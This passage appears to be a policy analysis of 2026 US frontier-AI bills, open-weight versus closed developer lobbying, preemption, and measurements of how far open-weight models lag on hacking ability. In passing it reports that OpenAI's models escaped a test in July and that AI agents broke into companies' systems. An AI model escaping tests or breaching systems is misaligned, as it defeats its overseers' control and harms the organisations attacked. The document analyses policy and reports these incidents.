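Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The new preemption clause covered only transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office still lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. But California's law on training data and state laws on children's safety would probably have survived.

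Civil society groups seem to have influenced this change more than developers did. The sponsors narrowed preemption after public criticism from such groups, while the companies that wanted a national standard had good reason to prefer the wider clause. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft and endorsed the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation was only partly satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

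One of its complaints was that the July bill gave whistleblowers no protected way to report violations. The June draft had a title on whistleblower protections, which a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, described as the draft's best-thought-out part. Those protections would have covered the whole industry and had no expiry date. Under the July bill, an employee could still report an incident confidentially, like any member of the public, but could be fired for it.

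It looks as if lobbyists had the employment title removed, but the sponsors may have left it out so that one committee could handle the bill. The FRONTIER Act contained only the parts of the June draft that concerned commerce, and employment law usually belongs to a different House committee. Without letters or drafts from the seven weeks between the two texts, a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

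### What the July text did about open weights

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing weights. Its list of substantial modifications also included releasing a model's weights, if this required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sold access to a model and published it three months later, as Mistral does, would therefore have had to report on the risks again before or at publication. This rule is sensible because publishing an unchanged model's weights still changes the danger it poses.

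The bill's duty to protect weights from theft covered only nonpublic weights, which avoided the oddity in Europe's rules. Its definition of a serious incident was less careful, because it included unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights. Permissive licences like Apache 2.0 let users modify a model, but if a developer's licence forbids some changes, each breach might count as an incident that the developer has to report. The bill could therefore have rewarded open-weight developers for putting fewer conditions in their licences.

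The bill also addressed marginal risk by excluding danger from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but only if they could find it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could not use this exclusion for its model's advice on making a weapon just because an earlier open-weight model gave the same advice. This partly solves the problem that each new release raises the baseline for measuring marginal risk. The developer might still argue that its model's help was "publicly available" under another part of the definition, so a court would probably have had to decide.

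The largest developers would have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is more favourable to open weights than a liability rule, because it includes the benefits users get for free, not just the developer's earnings.

But few open-weight developers would have needed such a judgment, because the requirement applied only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Meta would be covered, but a well-funded start-up could publish an equally capable model without that judgment. Regulators could raise the thresholds for these duties but not lower them, so they could not have used this power to cover cheap, distilled models.

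### Emergency orders

The July bill would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer not to train, release or internally use a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Developers could demand a hearing and go to court. Those that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

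These limits protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the expiry dates fit closed models better than open ones. If a closed model goes back on sale too early, its developer can take it offline again. A dangerous open-weight model would still be dangerous after 90 days, so the Secretary would need to justify blocking it about four times a year. If officials missed one deadline, the developer could publish the model, and the order would be useless from then on.

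The orders would also have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic might well have welcomed such a clause in June, when export controls took its models offline. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its reasons and defend them in court, unless it could show that it was acting on other grounds.

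### The Senate, OpenAI and Anthropic

By September the Senate was negotiating its own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce it the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described terms that Reuters had obtained from aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block some unsafe models, subject to appeal in federal court. The bill would also override state laws.

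The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered. If Reuters was right, the bill would have left out American open-weight developers because their models were weaker, at least until one of them caught up. The bill brought back SB 1047's duty of care two years later and added a power to block releases, which SB 1047 never had.

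Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. They did not ask for open-weight models to be regulated more or less strictly than closed ones.

OpenAI had made its own proposal a week earlier. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests: common testing protocols, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, written notice when a model gets around security controls, and mandatory alignment tests before deployment. OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Newsom had just signed. It called this approach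 "reverse federalism", because states would build a national standard for Congress to adopt later. In 2024, OpenAI had told Wiener that states should not legislate on the subject.

Most of OpenAI's list would bind open-weight and closed developers in the same way, except for monitoring. Meta could watch for misalignment during training and internal use, but not in every copy that people had downloaded. OpenAI had good reason to care about monitoring during training and internal use after its own models escaped a test in July, so the request isn't evidence that it was trying to hurt open-weight developers. But legislators would need to word the clause carefully so that it didn't cover downloaded copies.

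The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important duties in OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal framework depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. If a law required tests before anyone knew how to do them, the companies with the best research teams would probably end up designing them.

Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Hashim thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law and could forestall stronger regulation later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* criticised the draft in particular for taking effect only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, and for effectively making the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The July FRONTIER Act had nearly the same harm threshold and a similar limit on other agencies,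 so those features alone can't explain why Hashim preferred it to Anthropic's draft.

Anthropic's draft does not fit the pattern in Massachusetts, where in July the company had backed the stricter state bill and OpenAI the weaker one. By October, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory tests before deployment, while safety advocates were attacking Anthropic's draft as too weak. Perhaps Anthropic wanted a bill that a Republican Congress might pass. It was also about to go public, and investors dislike laws that can take a company's main product off the market.

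### SAFE, MONITOR and the new FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress had proposed three stronger bills by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer had published the text of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system.

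| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval for every advanced model | Commerce Secretary can block models judged too dangerous |
| Safety standards | No binding federal ones | Set through licensing | Government-set and binding |
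| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in any of the three bills. If the bills' rules apply equally to open and closed models, the MONITOR Act would change the most for open-weight developers. They would need permission before publishing, and the regulator could not undo a release after approving it, so it would have good reason to be stricter with them than with closed developers.

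The SAFE AI Act might suit a small open-weight developer better, even though Hashim considers it the strongest of the three. If the government does the testing, the developer may not have to pay a private firm. Government evaluators can also use classified knowledge of weapons that private ones lack. But a company with a large compliance department can more easily accommodate officials on site. The bill's test of models before internal use would cover the kind of accident OpenAI had in July.

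It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Such limits, like the pacing measures AI companies' employees discussed in their July petition, are easier to apply to closed models.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, anyone could download models as capable as today's best closed ones about a year before the Act's main rules began. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but would at first have to identify dangers without the Act's regular tests.

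Preemption had disappeared from all three bills. In June, Trahan had supported a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, but by December her own bill left stronger state laws in place. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Open-weight and closed developers had both spent heavily to get a single national rule, but they were losing on this point. This was probably due more to public alarm after a summer of AI break-ins than to any letter from a safety group.

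### How developers have responded

The SAFE AI Act's text was only three days old on 5 December, so companies' earlier requests are the best guide to their response. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for mandatory tests, and OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called that week for standards to keep people in control of AI. But the bill leaves all fifty states free to add their own rules, while OpenAI wanted a single standard. Anthropic's leaked draft suggests the company would resist giving officials broad powers to block a release.

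The MONITOR Act's licences would conflict directly with the requests of the companies behind the July letter on open weights. The revised FRONTIER Act would be easier for them to accept if it kept the July definitions, because Meta could then publish weights after reporting on the risks. At hearings that week, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the companies' best-connected lobbyist, over allegations that Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China. This left him poorly placed to ask Congress to trust open-weight developers.

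None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and Democrats will control the next one. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, giving lobbyists for both open-weight and closed developers another chance to change the text.

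## Does competition between the coalitions raise or lower the safety floor?

The bills that lapse in January will probably return, and developers will lobby over them again. Their rivalry could weaken or strengthen the resulting safety rules, and there are good reasons to expect either outcome.

The pessimistic prediction is that competition lowers the safety floor, because each side can seek an exemption from any rule that hurts it. If open-weight developers win an exemption, closed developers can complain that they are bound by a rule that spares their competitors, and a legislator who wants to end the dispute may reduce the duties for everyone. A coalition that can't get an exemption can try to block the bill. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, because opponents need to stop it only once as it moves through committees, two chambers and a governor or president. Companies can also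 warn that development will move to another state, or to China.

On the optimistic view, competition raises the safety floor because rivals scrutinize each other's proposals. If a closed developer proposes a duty that only closed developers can meet, it faces well-funded critics whose engineers can explain the problem to legislators. A developer that already pays for safety tests has a reason to demand that its competitors pay for them too. And if neither side can get rid of the other, both may accept a common minimum.

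### When strict standards spread

*Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, gives the best-known account of rising standards. Vogel found that product standards often became stricter, which he called the "California effect". Many people had feared the opposite, a "Delaware effect", named after the small state that attracts company registrations with laws that suit managers. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cleaner cars so that they could keep selling there. Congress later tightened the national limits towards California's. In Europe, German carmakers that already built cars to American limits supported stricter European ones, which French and Italian makers of small cars resisted.

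This mechanism works well for safety testing because the cost of testing is mostly fixed. A developer that has spent $20 million testing a model for California can send the same results to New York for little more than legal fees. It then has less reason to oppose New York's law and some reason to want the law to cover its rivals.

The mechanism also requires a government that can keep non-compliant products out. A state can refuse to register a car that breaks its rules, but it has no similar check on downloaded models. California can fine Meta, which has offices and customers there, but it has little power over a foreign laboratory that earns nothing in the state and publishes its weights online.

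The frontier laws have spread roughly as Vogel's account would suggest, but they have not always raised standards. Illinois raised its safety floor by adopting a law much like California's SB 53, while New York replaced a stricter text, before it took effect, with one closer to California's.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule can also lower safety without anybody lobbying for that result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that contribute to one product. A general developer trains an AI model and sets its initial level of safety. A specialist, such as a medical software company, then adapts the model and can add safety but can't remove any. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each pays for its own safety work, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort.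 A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both, and the companies are assumed to comply.

In the simplest version,

developer's profit = s × b − a²

specialist's profit = (1 − s) × b − (b − a)²

where a is the safety of the model that the developer hands over, b is the safety of the finished product, and s is the developer's share of the revenue. If they split the revenue equally and there is no rule, the developer stops at 0.25 and the specialist takes the product to 0.5. Each earns about 0.19.

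Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, just below its current level of 0.5. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless of where it starts, so it spends nothing on safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's profit nearly disappears. A minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.38. A minimum of 0.37 changes nothing, because the developer would then earn more by doing its share of the safety work.

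Laufer and colleagues prove that, under any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum of this kind backfires. They also prove that the right minimums for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Neither would go that far voluntarily, because each would be tempted to leave the work to the other. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to ask for regulation, as long as it binds their partners too.

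This is a warning about rules that fall only on the businesses that use models, which IBM and Databricks have favoured. Exempting the original developer of an open-weight model while leaving duties on the businesses that adapt it is the same kind of rule. But the effect should be weaker for free models, because a developer that gets little of the specialist's revenue already had little reason to spend on safety and so has less to cut. People who modify an AI model can also make it more dangerous, which the specialist in the theoretical model never does.

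The model has only one general developer, so it doesn't cover competition between open-weight and closed developers. To understand that competition, it helps to work out how much protection an exemption removes.

### How much time a closed-only rule can buy

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

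Suppose a closed developer finishes a model with a new hacking ability, and a rule makes it hold the model back for H months. Open-weight models are exempt, and the best of them reaches the same ability L months after the closed model was ready. The public gets the ability from whichever model arrives first, so

delay = the smaller of H and L

| Lag of open-weight models | 30-day review | Six-month hold | Permanent hold |
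|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months |
| 10 months | 1 month | 6 months | 10 months |

A rule that exempts open-weight models can therefore delay wide access by four to seven months at most, however strict it is with closed ones. The exemption doesn't affect a short review, which ends before the open-weight model arrives. It weakens the rule most when a government wants to keep an ability from the public for a long time, and it weakens the rule more as the lag shrinks. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months across different tasks. With a 22-month lag, a closed-only rule could have delayed wide access by nearly two years.

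The four-to-seven-month range is consistent with other measurements. The American testing centre CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January. But the lag can change quickly. Two closed models made unusually large advances in April, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict when open-weight models would repeat them. Kimi K3 was still well behind in July, but by mid-August Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3 as close to the American models.

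The formula also assumes that open-weight developers would make the same progress regardless of when the closed model is released. If they depend on distilling that model, they can't start until it is on sale, so a one-month review delays the open version by a month too. A permanent hold could delay it for much longer. The value of a closed-only rule therefore depends on how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, which American officials and the researchers who study these models still dispute.

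AISI based its estimate only on hacking tests, so the lag for biological weapons could be quite different. Its simulated networks had no active defenders. It also did little to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, so their true lag is probably somewhat shorter. However, counting from release dates can understate the lag, because a closed developer may have had its model for months before selling it.

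A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $850, an attacker could make ten attempts with a closed model or about 700 with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker on that test, but hundreds of attempts can partly make up for that.

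Ending the August exemption for American open-weight models would not necessarily delay access to new capabilities, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If the best American model is two months behind them, reviewing it delays no one, since equally capable models are already available. If it is two months ahead, a 30-day review delays access by one month and a refusal to allow publication delays it by two. The exemption therefore has very little effect on access until an American developer takes the lead.

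### Scoring the main episodes

The table scores each episode against the law as it stood the day before. The August framework and the September accord are voluntary, so they leave the floor unchanged.

| Episode | Coverage | Stringency | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto (2024) | No change; a rise lost | No change; a large rise lost | No change; a rise lost |
| SB 53 (2025) | Up, for open and closed models | Up slightly: disclosure and incident reports | Up slightly: fines of up to $1 million |
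| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No change; the AI Act already covers both kinds | Clearer, especially on testing modified versions | Through the Act, since August 2026 |
| Open-weight exemption (August 2026) | No change in law; the voluntary review omits open models | No change in law | None |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No change in law; six companies promise to take part | No change in law; promises of controls and audits | None |
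| Pending bills (December 2026) | Would rise | Would rise a lot | Would rise a lot |

No episode lowered a binding floor that already existed. In each case that safety groups count as a defeat, the floor failed to rise or rose less than it might have. The pessimistic prediction is therefore hard to test, because it depends on guessing what would have passed if the companies had not tried to shape the rules.

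The largest of those lost increases in the safety floor came when open-weight and closed developers were on the same side. Meta and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, the industry generally opposed New York's ban on risky releases, and both camps spent heavily on preemption. Rivalry can't easily explain these cases, and a united industry is a greater threat to safety legislation than a divided one.

When the two camps disagreed, the results were smaller and mixed. Open-source groups got SB 1047's impossible shutdown duty narrowed. That counts as exposing a bad rule, although their closed rivals had not written it. The August exemption is the clearest case of the open side getting special treatment. On the closed side, Anthropic demanded equal testing, but this had not led to a federal law by December.

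SB 53 comes closest to a common minimum. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI could all accept it because it contained few requirements they disagreed on. This kind of agreement brings more developers under the rules but limits how strict those rules are, so both predictions are partly right.

The threat that worked in these episodes was that burdening American open-weight developers would send their users to Moonshot and Alibaba in China, which officials could believe. A company moving its offices decided none of them. State frontier laws don't depend on where a developer has its headquarters, so leaving California would achieve little.

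### What developers do in practice

Exempting open-weight developers from safety rules would matter less if they took as much care as closed ones. The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table also gives the December 2025 grades.

| Company | Strongest models | December 2025 | July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Published safety framework |
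|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | Mixed | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.AI | Open | D | D− (0.88) | No |
| Alibaba | Mostly open | D− | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | Closed | D | F (0.65) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Open | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Mostly open | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

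The four closed developers average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a similar divide between the top three companies and the rest. But xAI, which is closed, received half Meta's score, so keeping its weights private doesn't make a company careful.

Nationality explains the last column better than release strategy does. All five American-owned companies have published a framework, and none of the four foreign ones has. The reviewers noted that the American companies were updating theirs as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests the laws are having some effect. Mistral complicates this, because it signed the whole European Code and still came last.

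The index is biased towards companies that publish a lot in English and have money for research. Chinese companies follow domestic rules that require less public documentation, though the institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also campaigns for stricter regulation, which gives it a reason to grade every company harshly, though not obviously a reason to prefer closed developers.

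Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, unlike Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after testers asked again a few times. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objecting. Open-weight developers could fairly reply that training models to refuse well does little to stop skilled attackers, who can easily remove the refusals, but that does not excuse making misuse equally easy for careless or lazy attackers.

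The American record has gaps too. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for publishing its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own framework. They pointed out that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Closed developers' lead is also less reassuring than the averages make it look. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company ran trials of how much its flagship model would help a real person cause harm, and hardly any had a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. OpenAI said outside testing of its models finished only after a period of broad internal use.

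The best evidence of a race to the bottom is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have also said they would support a coordinated slowdown, but none has offered to go first. If each company will stop only after the others have, all of them will keep going, even if they sincerely support a pause.

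That is a strong argument for a legal floor, but it isn't good evidence about competition between the open-weight and closed coalitions, because three of the four companies are closed and are competing with one another. Anthropic would have nearly the same problem with OpenAI if nobody had published a model's weights.

### Would restricting open models reduce safety?

Some defenders of open weights argue that a stricter rule would make the public less safe. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open-weight models are hard to control, but thinks an American retreat would leave the rest of the world using Chinese ones. The United States has most of the world's computing capacity and a large safety research community, so it is well placed to invent safeguards that are hard to remove and to spread them through its own releases. He adds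 that China would find an American proposal for joint standards more credible if the standards also bound American open-weight developers.

Gomes argues more broadly that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

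This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions made things worse. The smuggling case involves chips, and the survey covers public AI services that employers had forbidden, many of which are probably closed models. To show that a restriction backfires, Gomes would need evidence that the use it pushes elsewhere does more harm than the restriction prevents.

If people can switch to an equally capable Chinese model with no working safeguards, banning an American open-weight model reduces misuse only if the ban deters more people than the American model's safeguards would have stopped. Suppose 100 people would try to misuse the American model, and its safeguards would stop 20 of them. The government bans it, 90 of the 100 switch to the Chinese model, and ten give up. The ban has increased the number of people who succeed from 80 to 90. If the American safeguards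 would have stopped only five people, the ban reduces the number from 95 to 90.

Hedlin's argument therefore depends on safeguards that survive publication, which are mostly still at the research stage. It also depends on there being an equally capable foreign model. If there is one, a ban achieves little even in the second version of the example, and it takes a useful tool away from researchers and defenders. The case for holding back the American model is much stronger when it is better than anything else people can download, because those who switch get a worse model.

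The argument is also a weak objection to testing, because a 30-day review wouldn't make the United States abandon open models. Hedlin's own main proposal is similar to a test. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set standards for performance and safety. Open-weight developers might accept demanding standards, since the money would pay for the release. But a developer that didn't want the money could ignore the standards, so the scheme would improve some developers' practices but wouldn't raise the safety floor for all of them.

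### Incidents, China and voters

Security incidents also influenced these rules, and they explain the timing of several changes at least as well as lobbying does. The June order on testing followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. The August framework came weeks after AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The September accord followed more break-ins.

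Incidents may explain part of the open-weight exemption, because the models that had escaped and broken into other companies' systems belonged to closed developers. An official responding only to the news might have written a rule for closed models without hearing from Nvidia.

Competition with China would lead to a slightly different outcome, with lenient treatment for both open and closed American developers and restrictions on foreign ones. The voluntary framework, the chip rule and the advisory on distillation fit this pattern quite well. But competition with China doesn't explain why closed American models faced a review and open ones did not, unless officials thought America was losing in open models, as many did.

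Public opinion and elections probably matter most for the pending bills. In November voters turned against data centres and gave Democrats control of the next Congress. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Within about a month of the election, members of Congress proposed three bills stronger than anything the large developers had asked for. But Congress had been discussing tougher rules since the summer, so the election can't be the only cause.

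Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought technological change had made a congressional task force's earlier recommendations obsolete. A president who prefers voluntary promises can keep the safety floor low even if every developer asks for a higher one.

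These causes also affect one another. Governments are more willing to listen to safety groups after an incident and to Nvidia after a Chinese model release. The coalitions may have more influence over which clauses a government writes than over whether it acts.

### A comparison that would isolate the coalitions

Comparing clauses within the same bills would show the effect of competition on safety rules better than comparing places with strong and weak coalitions, because companies lobby hardest where a bill that threatens them is likely to pass. Some clauses, such as a duty to shut down every copy of a model, affect open-weight developers much more than closed ones, while others, such as whistleblower protection, affect both about equally. An incident or an election should change both types of clause, but lobbying by the open-weight coalition should mainly change the clauses that affect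 open-weight developers most.

Suppose researchers collected bills from many states and counted how many clauses survived from the first draft to the final text:

| | Clauses that mainly affect open-weight developers | Clauses that affect both equally |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight coalition active | 30% survive | 50% survive |
| Open-weight coalition absent | 60% survive | 55% survive |

Clauses the coalition dislikes survive 20 percentage points less often than other clauses in states where it is active, and 5 points more often in states where it is absent. The 25-point difference would estimate the coalition's effect, after allowing for general differences in legislators' strictness between the two groups of states. Researchers would still have to judge whether each deleted clause would have improved safety, because deleting a shutdown duty that is impossible to meet is different from deleting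 a testing requirement.

They would also need lobbying unrelated to frontier bills. Meta may have done some when it built political groups in Texas and Illinois, partly because of state laws on children's safety. If open-weight clauses later did worse in states like these than in similar states without a Meta group, the frontier bills would be a less likely reason for Meta's presence.

Only three states have frontier laws so far, far too few for these percentages to mean much. The next Congress offers a smaller test. Before the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are reintroduced, researchers could record which of their clauses divide the coalitions. Meta's requests would be especially informative because it now keeps its strongest model closed. If it stops fighting rules on published weights that it opposed in 2024, commercial interest will be one likely reason.
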